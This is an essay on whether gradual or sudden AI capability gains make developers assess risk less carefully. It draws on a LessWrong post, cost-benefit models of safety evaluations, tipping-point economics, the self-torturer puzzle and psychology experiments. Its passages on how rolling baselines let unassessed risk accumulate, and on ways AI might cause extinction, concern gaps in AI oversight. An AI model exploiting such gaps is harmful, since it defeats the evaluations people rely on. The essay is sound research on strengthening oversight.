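# Gradual and sudden capability gains: which makes AI researchers assess risk more carefully

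## The question and where it comes from

AI systems can improve through many small steps or a few large jumps, and people who study AI risk disagree about which pattern is more dangerous. The disagreement is partly about the systems themselves and partly about whether the people who build them assess a danger more carefully when it grows gradually or when it appears suddenly.

On 29 June 2020, a writer using the name KR offered an answer on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate about advanced AI. The post was called "How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes from AGI?", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. KR wrote that if AI abilities grow slowly, researchers seem more likely to "take each small step without carefully evaluating the risks every time". KR expected them to stop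 and think before a sudden danger, because they could see the threshold they were about to cross. KR had expanded the post from a shorter note, and also reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### KR's argument

KR reached the claim by asking how societies have treated dangerous technologies. Mostly they gave one up when the harm was plain or when they lost little by doing so. The harm from DDT was plain because it was driving several bird species towards extinction. Societies lost little by giving up chemical weapons, which were of little use against a prepared army, or airships, which were already losing to aeroplanes. KR could think of only two inventions that had raised a serious fear of global catastrophe in advance, the atomic bomb and CERN's particle collider, with early genetic engineering as an arguable third. Scientists took both fears seriously, studied them, found no real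 danger and went ahead. KR compares these two cases to a sudden jump in AI because each had a clear threshold, the moment when somebody set off the bomb or started the collider, whereas gradual gains in ability have none.

Each more capable system that causes no catastrophe gives people some reason to think that the next one won't either. KR found it plausible that gradual adoption would lead everyone to dismiss concerns as alarmist, and thought this reaction would not be entirely unreasonable. The post compares it to using a calculator. KR never checks a calculator's sums by hand, because the calculator is much more reliable than KR, and so would never notice one that occasionally gave subtly wrong answers. People could instead come to see AI as they see nuclear power, which everybody knows needs extensive safety measures, but KR thought this less likely.

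KR called this a guess from "very limited examples", and it rests on only two cases. Both ended with a reassuring answer, so, as KR pointed out, nobody knows whether a worrying one would have stopped the work. KR expected people to halt a dangerous project if it was clear which project was dangerous, the arguments were easy to follow, and nobody could easily show the disaster to be very unlikely. A jump in capability that surprises its developers fails the first condition, and nobody will have studied it beforehand.

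KR concludes in the post that slow takeoff is probably safer overall, partly because engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a problem before it becomes a catastrophe. But KR worried that this advantage depends on people using it, which takes competent institutions or luck.

A year earlier, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had been more hopeful about how people would behave. In AI Impacts' August 2019 interview, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those now most worried about the long-term future did nothing more. Shah's main reason was that AI would develop gradually, which would let researchers correct a system while it was in use. Shah expected them to fix safety problems properly instead of patching over them and redeploying. Shah also expected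 the institutions that build AI to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

Shah and KR could both be right. Shah was mostly talking about fixing problems after they appear, and KR about looking for them before each step. A laboratory might be very good at fixing problems and still rarely look ahead. That would be tolerable for most faults, but not for a first failure too large to recover from.

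### Takeoff, steps and jumps

Takeoff is the passage from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. LessWrong's index page defines a soft, or slow, takeoff as lasting years or decades, and a hard, or fast, one as lasting minutes, days or months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, instead used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and put those lasting months or years in a middle category. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test in 2018, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is slow only compared with a fast takeoff. Ajeya Cotra makes the same point on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In the "slow" picture, the world still goes from automated science to science-fiction technology within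 years. In the fast picture, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of automating its own research, and centuries' worth of inventions follow in months, weeks or days.

None of these definitions specifies how large each step is. A takeoff could last six months and consist of two hundred small improvements, each in line with the one before. Another could last ten years and include one enormous leap. KR's title is about speed, but the argument depends on step size and on whether anyone can see a threshold coming. Speed and step size do interact, since six months leaves little time to assess two hundred improvements.

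An incremental gain is a small improvement over the previous system. A capability jump is an improvement much larger than expected from the previous trend. Some gains are neither. For example, a developer that releases one model every two years in a fast-moving field will deliver a large gain that was predictable from the trend.

*Discontinuous progress investigation*, a set of historical case studies by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years early the progress came compared with the past trend. Suppose a machine's score has risen by 2 points a year and one invention adds 40 points overnight. That is a jump of 20 years, because the old trend would have taken that long to add 40 points. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is 10 to 100 years, large if it is 100 years or more, and robust if the break with the past trend is clear.

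Technologies do sometimes jump ahead of their past trend, but rarely. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, an April 2020 update from AI Impacts covering 37 technological trends, Katja Grace counted ten robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five equal to between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier trend was too unclear to tell whether they were real breaks. So about three in four apparent jumps were open to dispute, even with decades of hindsight.

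A ten-year threshold is also too coarse for modern AI. The AI developer Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models, on an index where that trend rose by about 13.6 points a year, which puts the model about five months ahead of the trend. People in the field would notice a jump like that, but it falls far short of the ten years required by the historical standard. For AI, it makes sense to keep measuring distance from the trend but drop the ten-year threshold.

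A risk assessment is a deliberate study, made before a decision, of what harm a system could do and how likely that harm is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes what such a study can involve. Some developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with only basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for that ability, they might ask novices to simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much more often the helped group succeeds. That test is slow and expensive, whereas a developer could rerun last year's automated quiz overnight. Both are assessments, so the depth of an assessment matters as well as whether it took place.

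### Three claims in one

KR's sentence is ambiguous. "Every time" suggests that researchers will assess small steps less often, while "carefully" suggests that they will assess them less thoroughly. Many readers will also infer that people who advance by small steps run more total risk by the time they reach a given capability, but KR did not draw that conclusion.

The claims about frequency and depth can be true even if the claim about total risk is false. In an invented example, two laboratories start from the same system and want to reach the same, much more capable one. Leap Lab makes a single jump that would carry a 10% chance of disaster without any assessment. A thorough assessment lasting half a year cuts that to 5%. Step Lab takes ten small steps and assesses only two of them, so hastily that it reduces the risk of each by just a fifth. But every step stays close to a system that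 the engineers already understand, so the risk per step before any assessment is only 0.3%. The chance of at least one disaster over all ten steps is about 2.8%, which makes Step Lab safer than Leap Lab even though it assessed risk less carefully.

Raising the risk of each small step to 1% reverses the answer. Step Lab's total risk is then about 9.2%, nearly double Leap Lab's. The two labs' totals are equal when each step carries a risk of a little over 0.5%.

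The 1% case is roughly what happens if small steps divide the same danger into ten equal parts and people check less. The 0.3% case is what happens if going slowly reduces the danger itself. KR grants that a smaller change from a system known to be safe is less likely to be suddenly catastrophic, but warns that a series of small risks need not add up to less than one big one. So observing how carefully people behave can't settle the claim about total risk, which also depends on a fact about the technology, namely how quickly danger falls as steps get smaller.

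### Small by which measure?

All of this assumes that someone can tell a small step from a large one. That is often hard in AI, because the same change can be small on one measure and large on another.

A language model first learns to predict a huge body of text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it still predicts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers use this loss, along with other measurements, to set limits that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks. Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A developer could get a far more useful system by putting an old base model through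 a much better second stage, and the loss would not change.

The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, is another example. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of progress. On three of them, the best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. On the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems where a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best, though there was little data from before reasoning models, so a break could have been missed. Still, anyone asked in 2024 whether this was a jump could honestly have answered yes or no. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and neither subject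 is an obvious proxy for danger.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale can measure the size of a capability gain. Scores can roughly rank models, but equal differences in score need not reflect equal differences in ability. Epoch AI's general capability index rises in a fairly straight line, while the evaluator METR's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time, rises increasingly steeply. Lewis regards these as essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical scales. If the time horizon measured ability directly, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress combined, although the version numbers suggest a minor update.

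Lewis also imagines a developer that has a powerful unreleased model. It could publish the model all at once or work up to it through a hundred releases, each slightly better than the last. The final model is the same, but a chart that counts each new leader as one step up would show one step in the first case and a hundred in the second.

"Incremental" may describe a movement on some metric, a label the developer chose, or the impression of whoever decides about testing. No single one of these meanings suits every purpose. The label and the impression drive how often and how deeply people test, but total risk depends on how much the dangerous abilities actually changed. The bad case for KR's worry is a step that looks small to the people in charge but is large in the ability that matters.

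### What would count as evidence

Assessment frequency is best compared between large and small capability gains by the same developer under the same rules. Evidence that developers regularly assess large gains but release small ones without assessment would support KR, especially if a series of small gains added up to a large change that nobody had assessed as a whole. The claim fails for developers who assess every release, or who assess all changes on fixed dates. It also fails if developers release large gains without assessment about as often as small ones.

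The depth of an assessment can be judged by how long the testing took, whether outsiders took part, and whether anyone ran new trials with people or just cited results from the previous model. The most capable models may get the most thorough tests regardless of how large their last gain was, and rules and habits also change over the years. The informative cases are those that separate capability from the size of the gain, such as a small gain by an already dangerous system or a large one by a weak system. If thoroughness follows the absolute level of capability, KR's explanation is wrong even where large jumps do get more attention.

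Total risk is the hardest to test, because the relevant disasters are rare or have never happened. Accidents and near misses in other industries can show whether small approved changes add up to dangers that nobody assessed. But they can't show how much risk each step carries in AI, and the invented laboratories show how much the answer depends on that number.

A skipped assessment is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because a careful researcher might also skip one if last month's study still covers this month's model.

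## When skipping an assessment makes sense: the cost of checking small steps

A risk assessment takes staff, money and time, so skipping it makes sense when the risk is so small that the assessment would cost more than the harm it could prevent. But skipping many assessments for this reason can leave a large risk that nobody has studied.

### The value of one assessment

Suppose a step would cause harm L with probability h. An assessment costs c. If the step is one that would have caused the harm, the assessment prevents it with probability d. Without an assessment, the expected loss is h × L. With one, the expected loss falls to (1 − d) × h × L, but the developer has also paid c. The assessment is therefore worth its cost when

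d × h × L > c

The cost c includes the testers' wages and any delay to the release. The probability d depends on both the tests and the developer, because finding a danger prevents harm only if someone then fixes the system or holds it back. If testers spot the danger 80% of the time and managers act on 60% of the warnings, d is only 0.48.

Dividing a big change into small steps reduces h for each step. It may not reduce c at all, since a trial with human volunteers takes about as long for a slightly better model as for a much better one. So assessments are less often worth doing for small steps.

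Their risks still add up. Cumulative risk is the chance that at least one step in a series causes the harm:

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

The product is the chance that every step passes safely, and subtracting it from one gives the total risk. When the risks are tiny, the total is close to their sum, so twenty steps at 0.1% each give 1.98%, compared with a sum of 2%. Twenty steps at 5% each give 64%, well short of the sum of 100%.

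### One jump or twenty steps

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured h for advanced AI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe several ways AI might cause human extinction but decline to estimate the probability.

Suppose that getting from today's system to a much more capable one carries a total risk of 2%, however many steps it takes. The harm L is 1,000 and an assessment costs 1, both in units of, say, a million dollars, and d is 0.5.

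A developer who makes the whole move in one jump gains 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 10 from an assessment that costs 1, so the assessment is clearly worth doing. The expected total cost is about 11, with 10 from the remaining risk and 1 from the assessment.

If the same move is split into twenty equal steps, each carries a risk of about 0.1%. Assessing a step then gains only 0.5, less than the assessment costs. Skipping all twenty assessments leaves the full 2% risk and an expected cost of about 20. Assessing every step halves the risk but costs 20 in studies, for a total of about 30.

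A developer who weighs each assessment separately will therefore study the jump and skip every small step, as KR predicted. The developer is neither lazy nor overconfident, yet the chance of disaster ends up at 2% with the small steps and 1% with the jump.

The developer can do better by using one assessment for several steps. If an assessment made before one step also holds for the next three, it covers a risk of 0.4%, gains 2 and costs 1. Five such assessments cover the whole route and bring the total to about 15.

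| Route | Assessments | Chance of disaster | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump, not assessed | 0 | 2% | 20 |
| One jump, assessed | 1 | 1% | 11 |
| Twenty steps, none assessed | 0 | 2% | 20 |
| Twenty steps, all assessed | 20 | 1% | 30 |
| Twenty steps, one assessment per four | 5 | 1% | 15 |

The value of a study depends heavily on how many steps its results apply to. A study that holds for only two steps is worth roughly the effort it takes. If the results held for all twenty, assessing the gradual route would take as little effort as assessing the jump.

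The comparison so far uses the same d for the jump and the small steps. It may well be lower for the jump, since testers know less about a system unlike any they have handled. An assessed jump costs 21 − 20d in total, which is 15 when d is 0.3. If the jump's d is lower than 0.3, the jump is worse than the twenty steps with five assessments. At d = 0.2, for instance, it costs 17 and leaves a 1.6% chance of disaster. Assessing the jump remains worthwhile until d drops to 0.05. So when the jump's d is between 0.05 and 0.3, a developer who jumps is right to assess the jump, but would have been better off taking the twenty steps with five assessments.

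The case for skipping also depends on L being only a thousand times c. If the harm were twice as large, even a single small step would roughly justify its own assessment. For a disaster on the scale that worried KR, the ratio would be far higher. If a study costs $10 million, the harm would be $1 trillion and d is 0.5, then any step with a risk above 0.002% deserves assessment. The small steps in the example carry about fifty times that risk. A developer who skipped them because of the cost would have to believe that the true risk was tiny, or that the study would almost never change the outcome.

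### When skipping is a mistake

Some developers will skip assessments that are worth their cost. One way to make this mistake is to round small risks to zero. In the example, rounding doesn't affect the decision about a single step, because skipping that assessment was right anyway. It matters when somebody proposes one study for the next four steps. The study is worth twice what it costs, but it looks like a waste of money if the risk of each step has been rounded to zero.

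A developer may also bear only part of the harm. If it would suffer 30% of L and the public the rest, it would still assess the jump, because it would gain 3 at a cost of 1. It would not pay for a study covering four small steps, because it would gain only 0.6. In this example, any developer that bears between 10% and 50% of the harm will assess the jump and skip the small steps, even when it knows the risks exactly and can reuse its studies. Society would then lose 20 when it could have lost 15. A developer that bears less than 10% won't assess the jump either.

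Sharing a risk among several parties has a similar effect. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) models people who draw on a common resource, such as a freshwater reservoir that seawater will ruin if the water falls below some unknown level. Each person keeps any extra water they take, but everyone shares the added risk. In one numerical example, a sole owner who knows that about 38% of the resource is safe to use will not risk taking more. Ten people acting separately will risk it unless they already know that more than 60% is safe. AI developers racing each other are in a similar position if each gets the revenue from its own release and all would suffer from a disaster.

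The remaining mistake concerns the baseline, the earlier model a developer compares a new one with. Suppose each model scores 10% higher than the last on some measure of dangerous ability, and the developer assesses any model that scores more than 40% above the baseline, which here is the last model it assessed. It assesses the first model, which scores 110. The next three score 121, 133 and 146, all within 40% of 110, so the first assessment still covers them. The fifth scores 161, which is 46% above 110, so it needs a new assessment. Under this rule, the developer assesses the first, fifth, ninth, thirteenth and seventeenth models, which gives the total cost of 15.

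If the developer compares each model with the one just before it, the gain is always 10%, so the rule never calls for a second assessment. The twentieth model scores more than six times as high as the first, but only the first has been assessed. Sixteen of the twenty steps have gone unassessed, and the expected total is about 19, even though every comparison was accurate and the developer followed its own rule.

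Developers can keep small steps from adding up unassessed by comparing each new model with the last one they assessed, as Anthropic did when it set one of its triggers at a fourfold increase in effective compute. This fails if a quick check counts as an assessment, because each check then resets the baseline to a model that no one has examined closely.

### Stepping towards a hidden threshold

The worked example kept the total risk at 2% for both routes. Many people would expect small steps to lower that risk, since a developer can stop at the first sign of trouble. Economists have studied this question in models of tipping points, where a system changes abruptly once it passes a level nobody knows beforehand.

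*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker managing a world economy whose climate might tip irreversibly at some unknown temperature. In each period, the policymaker sees how the climate has responded. If it hasn't tipped, any threshold must lie above the temperatures reached so far. Accounting for the risk of tipping raised the optimal carbon tax, increasingly so over time, and lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

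The pair wrote out the risk of each step in a companion study with three possible tipping points. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, treat every temperature up to a ceiling of 7.8°C of warming as equally likely to be a given threshold. If warming now stands at T and the next step takes it to T′, the chance of crossing that threshold is

(T′ − T) / (7.8 − T)

Going from 1°C to 3°C in one step therefore carries a risk of 2 / 6.8, or about 29%. Making the same change in four half-degree steps carries risks of about 7.4%, 7.9%, 8.6% and 9.4%. These combine to the same 29%, because both routes pass through the same temperatures and would hit the same threshold.

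The risk per step rises with each safe step, because each one rules out some low thresholds, so a threshold ahead, if there is one, must lie in a narrower range. KR expected a run of safe AI systems to reassure people, but that reassurance is harder to justify when the risk is rising. A run of successes is good evidence about the next attempt when every attempt faces the same odds, as with the thousandth sum on the same calculator, but it is much weaker evidence when every step reaches an untested level of capability. People could still be right to relax if they had some reason, beyond the safe steps themselves, to think that danger was most likely early on.

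*A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) deals with a resource whose reserves rise and fall partly by chance. The owner risks crossing the tipping point, and learns more about where it is, only when reserves fall to a new low. By the same reasoning, a developer could reasonably skip a full assessment of a cheap model that is weaker than one already in wide use, provided it is weaker in every dangerous respect and people will use it in the same ways.

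Diekert analyzed a model of this kind in which a step reveals only whether the new level is safe, and crossing the threshold is equally disastrous however far one overshoots. Splitting a move into smaller steps then gains nothing, because the total risk is the same and the benefits arrive later. The best policy is either to take one step of the right size and then stop for good, or never to move at all. Diekert compares this to blowing up a balloon, where small puffs don't reveal how close it is to bursting.

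So a gradual approach is safer only if the real situation differs from the balloon in some way. Warning signs may show that the threshold is near before anyone crosses it, or the harm may depend on how far past the threshold the system goes. Diekert gives this dependence as one of two reasons for the gradual learning in Lemoine and Traeger's climate model. The other is that the model's economy can't change its capital stock overnight, so it has to move in stages whether or not that is safer. AI developers who lack the chips for a bigger model also take small steps because they have to.

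Small steps can greatly reduce harm by limiting how far a developer overshoots a threshold. In the example of twenty steps with a 2% total risk, suppose that harm is 100 per step of overshoot. A developer who jumps the whole way and crosses a threshold will overshoot by ten steps on average, for a harm of 1,000 and an expected loss of 20. One who takes single steps and stops at the first sign of harm will overshoot by half a step on average, for a harm of 50 and an expected loss of 1, even with no assessments. This is the strongest case for Rohin Shah's hope that gradual progress lets researchers correct faults as they appear, but it requires the first harm to be visible and small enough to survive.

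People also have a reason to experiment when they can undo the harm. *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) studies a manager who repeatedly chooses a pollution level and can repair the damage, at a cost, after crossing the threshold. The manager can use what they learn from crossing it in later choices, whereas anything learned from an irreversible disaster comes too late to help.

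Stopping at the first sign of harm also fails if the sign comes late. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare this to skating on thin ice. The first crack makes a collapse inevitable, but the ice holds for a while, and a skater who turns back will suffer less when it breaks. In their general model, the planner can see only the collapse, not the crack, so a planner who has seen no catastrophe may already have triggered one. They call the probability of this the "legacy of the past".

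The risk left over from past steps depends on how quickly they came. Suppose, again for illustration, that the harm appears a year after its trigger on average, with the same chance of appearing each month until it does. Two developers have each taken the twenty steps and seen nothing go wrong, so both could report twenty safe releases. The first spread the steps evenly over ten years, and the chance that a disaster is already on its way is about 0.2%. The second took them all in the last two months, and the chance is about 1.8%, almost all of the original risk.

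How the planner should respond to a large legacy depends on whether preparation would help. If backing off would greatly reduce the damage, Liski and Salanié find that the planner should retreat, wait, and return to the earlier level once enough time has passed without incident. In that case a pause can partly substitute for an assessment. If backing off would achieve little, a larger legacy is a reason to push further and enjoy the gains while they last. In their simulated pandemic, a planner who cares mostly about economic output lets infections level off at 50 units when sure that no collapse is coming, and at 110 when sure that one is. That result follows from the model's assumptions, but it would be an alarming policy if the planner had misjudged how much preparation could help.

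All of these planners know how far they have come. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2024) study decision-makers who can't observe what their predecessors did. When the record is visible, decision-makers can reconstruct how the danger has built up and follow the best path. The paper uses the case where the record is hidden to look for a foundation for the Precautionary Principle, the rule that people should act cautiously unless they know what an action will cause. A developer who looks only at the previous model also misses the accumulated total, but tends to respond with less caution.

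Delay, like a small step, can look harmless. In Lemoine and Traeger's model with three tipping points, delaying good policy by up to fifty years hardly changes the right carbon tax on the day it begins. But waiting until 2050 costs $1.9 trillion, even if governments switch to the best policy as soon as the climate crosses a threshold. The cost rises to $3.9 trillion if governments ignore the first threshold and never switch unless the climate crosses a second.

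### The self-torturer

Adding up small risks works if each is greater than zero. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Warren Quinn, 1990) describes a harder case, in which each step seems to do no harm.

*The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, discusses a version of the puzzle in which a man wears a device that passes electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between neighbouring ones. Each week he may move up one setting, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He receives $10,000 for each increase, according to The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009). Every week the offer looks like free money. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly return it all to be back at 0.

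He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Standard theories of rational choice rule out such circular preferences. Telling him to follow his preferences doesn't help him decide where to stop, because he always prefers another number to the one he is at.

In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Chappell replies that the steps only seem harmless, because our interest in avoiding pain is graded, so a little more pain is a little worse. Money also matters less as a person gets richer, so a few increases can be worth taking even though a large number, on average, are not. As an invented example, suppose each increase in current lowers the man's wellbeing by 1 unit and the nth payment raises it by 100/n. The first payment adds 100 units and the hundredth adds 1. He should stop at setting 100, where he is about 419 units better off than at the start. If he goes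 on to 1,000, he ends up about 250 units worse off than at the start.

This treats the puzzle as the cost model with very small numbers, and for AI risk that seems largely right. A 0.1% chance of disaster is a definite amount of risk even if nobody can perceive it. But measurement error can put developers in the man's position. Suppose a safety test has a margin of error of three points and each new model scores one point worse than the last. Comparing each model with the one before it will show no clear difference, yet after twenty models the score will have fallen by twenty points. Testing the newest model against a much older one would reveal the decline, just as the man can easily tell setting 500 from setting 0, but the developer still wouldn't know from that test at which model to stop.

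Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, think the puzzle comes from projects that have no definite moment of completion. Living a life free of serious pain is such a project. No single increase in pain ruins it, but enough of them will, so a rational person has to stop somewhere, even though there is no particular setting at which he must. Luke Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that most vague projects only give rise to the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. That paradox is about vague words, and Elson denies that it is a reason to revise the theory of rational choice. He thinks Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument fails for the self-torturer too.

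The dispute matters less to a developer than to a philosopher, because both views allow that an arbitrary stopping place can be a good one. The worked example's interval of four models is arbitrary. Checking every third model would take only slightly more work, and either interval is much better than waiting for a step that looks dangerous by itself.

A common practical answer is that the man should choose a stopping point at the start and keep to it. But when he reaches it, the next increase will feel no different from the last, the $10,000 will still be on offer, and he will wonder why an old plan should bind him. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Douglas Portmore accepts that, at every step, moving up may satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that it can still fail another condition for being what he ought to do. A developer with a fixed schedule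 of assessments will face the same temptation to abandon the plan, because when an assessment is due, the newest model will usually be only slightly better than the last.

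## How people judge gradual and abrupt change: the experiments

The self-torturer is hypothetical, and the puzzle stipulates his preferences. Psychologists have studied whether real people lose track of a change that arrives in small steps, using jars of coins, imaginary spacecraft, weather and bribes. None of the studies below had a research team assess an AI model, so their relevance to KR's claim depends on how closely each task resembles deciding whether a new model needs a careful look.

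### Watching dishonesty grow

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) is the closest match to the claim but also the least trustworthy. It tests whether people who check others' work accept cheating more readily when it grows gradually. Gino and Bazerman give the example of an accountant who audits the same company for four years. In one version, the accounts are clean for three years and break the law in the fourth. In the other, the company stretches the rules a little further each year and ends up with the same illegal accounts. Gino and Bazerman expected accountants to approve the illegal accounts more often in the gradual version, because people judge new behavior against what they accepted last time.

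The first study had 76 participants, mostly students. They looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each shown with an estimate of how much money the jar held. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then an estimate of $14 in round 11. The other group saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. Both groups then judged identical estimates until round 16.

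Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they approved. The computer checked one round in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was more than 10% off. Approving a false $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents, so a participant who knew it was false still gained about 6 cents on average. These incentives resemble those of a safety tester whose employer would rather release the product.

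Over the last six rounds, the gradual group approved 52% of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group 24%. Three more studies found the same pattern when participants were paid differently.

| Study | People | Approvers' pay | Approval, gradual | Approval, abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of each approved estimate, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | As in study 1 | 43% | 12% |
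| 3, with incentives | 73 | As in study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

The rates for study 2 cover only rounds 11 and 12, because participants then guessed the jar's contents themselves and were paid for accuracy. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23. Someone who thinks a jar holds $11.14 should refuse anything above about $12.25, so the typical participant hadn't simply come to believe the jar held $14.

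In Study 3, the gradual group also spent less time on each decision, 5.6 seconds compared with 7.4 for the abrupt group. It completed fewer word fragments, such as F R _ _ _, with words like "fraud". If these figures were sound, they would support both halves of KR's sentence, since people would be checking small steps more hastily as well as more leniently.

Even if the data are genuine, some details look odd. In study 1, the gradual group's approval rate went from 26% in round 11, when the estimate rose by another 40 cents, to 61% in round 12, when the estimates stopped rising. People may therefore have been responding to the pause more than to the slow climb. Study 2 also contains an error. Its main test counts 200 decisions, but 74 people judging two rounds each make 148. The published statistic, 24.10, is the result of entering the percentages as if they were counts out of 100. With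 the correct counts it falls to about 17.9, which is still far beyond chance, so the mistake is harmless. It is also no sign of tampering.

### The reliability of Gino's data

The reason to distrust the study is the record of its first author, Francesca Gino. Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, alerted Harvard to evidence of fraud in four studies she had co-authored. Harvard investigated, and its report became public because Gino had sued Harvard and the bloggers. A forensic firm working for Harvard had compared the published data from one 2020 study with the original file in Gino's survey account. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, used that comparison to work out how the values had changed between the two files to produce the published result.

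Journals retracted all four papers. In May 2025, Harvard's governing board revoked Gino's tenure and ended her employment (GBH News, *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). Gino denies the allegations. A federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims against Harvard in early November 2026. Chavez (2026) notes in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* that the ruling did not decide whether she had committed misconduct. Harvard's counterclaim, which alleges that she gave the university a falsified dataset in her defence, is ongoing. Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, 2026). The bloggers, posting jointly as Joe Leif Uri, described evidence of fraud in a fifth paper, a 2011 article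 on extraverted leaders (*Data Falsificada #5*, 2026).

The penny-jar paper is not one of those five, but it has an entry on Many Co-Authors, an online platform that invited all 143 of Gino's co-authors to report who had collected the data for each study and who still held it. The platform posts their answers without checking them. Max Bazerman answered that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies. He also said that he had never had the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims.

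A result should count for almost nothing when its own co-author has disowned it and can't produce the data, although one failed replication can't prove that the effect is zero. The idea behind the result may still be right, and if so, other people's data ought to show it.

### Weather that stops being remarkable

Some of the better evidence comes from climate research. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Frances Moore, Nick Obradovich and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the continental United States. People posted more about the weather in weeks when the temperature was unusual for their county and the time of year, but this effect faded if the county had seen similar temperatures in recent years. The data fitted best if people based their idea of normal on the weather of roughly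 the previous two to eight years.

The researchers also measured the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures still made posts gloomier after people had stopped remarking on the weather, so people still minded the temperature even though they no longer treated it as news.

A baseline that trails behind the present has a simple consequence. Suppose something rises steadily by g a year, and people compare today with what was normal L years ago. The change they perceive is

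g × L

which stays the same however long the rise continues. If the climate warms by 0.02°C a year and the lag is five years, the weather always seems 0.1°C warmer than normal. That is as true after a century as after a decade, although by then the total warming is 2°C. Moore and colleagues' own projections came out much like this. Measured against such a moving baseline, the temperature anomalies they projected for the rest of the century were hard to tell from zero.

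In AI the lag would probably be shorter, because new models replace old ones within months. On the index where Anthropic's earlier models gained 13.6 points a year, a tester whose sense of normal lagged by six months would see a gain of about 7 points for as long as that trend held, whether the latest model was harmless or nearly dangerous. The tester would notice if progress sped up but would have no sense of how capable the models had become. The rule that compares each model with the one just before it has the same fault, though here the fault comes from the tester's memory rather than a written rule.

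The same reasoning implies that a jump gets attention only for a while. Six months after a 40-point jump, the tester would regard the new level as ordinary. If nobody had assessed the system by then, it would no longer seem natural to do so.

These Twitter users were ordinary people chatting, though, and nobody had asked them to assess anything. Climate scientists live through the same weather but don't lose sight of the trend, because they keep records and consult them. A laboratory is in the scientists' position if it stores its old models and reruns its tests on them, but closer to that of the Twitter users if it relies on its staff's impressions.

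### The same trend as a slope or a switch

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues varied only how they presented a warming trend. Their main series of experiments had 799 participants. Some saw a town's temperatures over the years, which drifted upwards. Others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The two records reflected equivalent warming.

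People who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher than people who saw temperatures. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66% of the temperature group. This moderate effect held up across several experiments. The researchers concluded from computer modelling and follow-up experiments with another 398 people that the yes-or-no record creates the illusion of a sudden shift in a gradual trend.

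Liu and colleagues showed that people take a change more seriously when it appears to come all at once, even when the underlying trend is the same. This is the core of KR's claim. However, they asked how serious the change seemed, and concern is only a first step towards funding a study.
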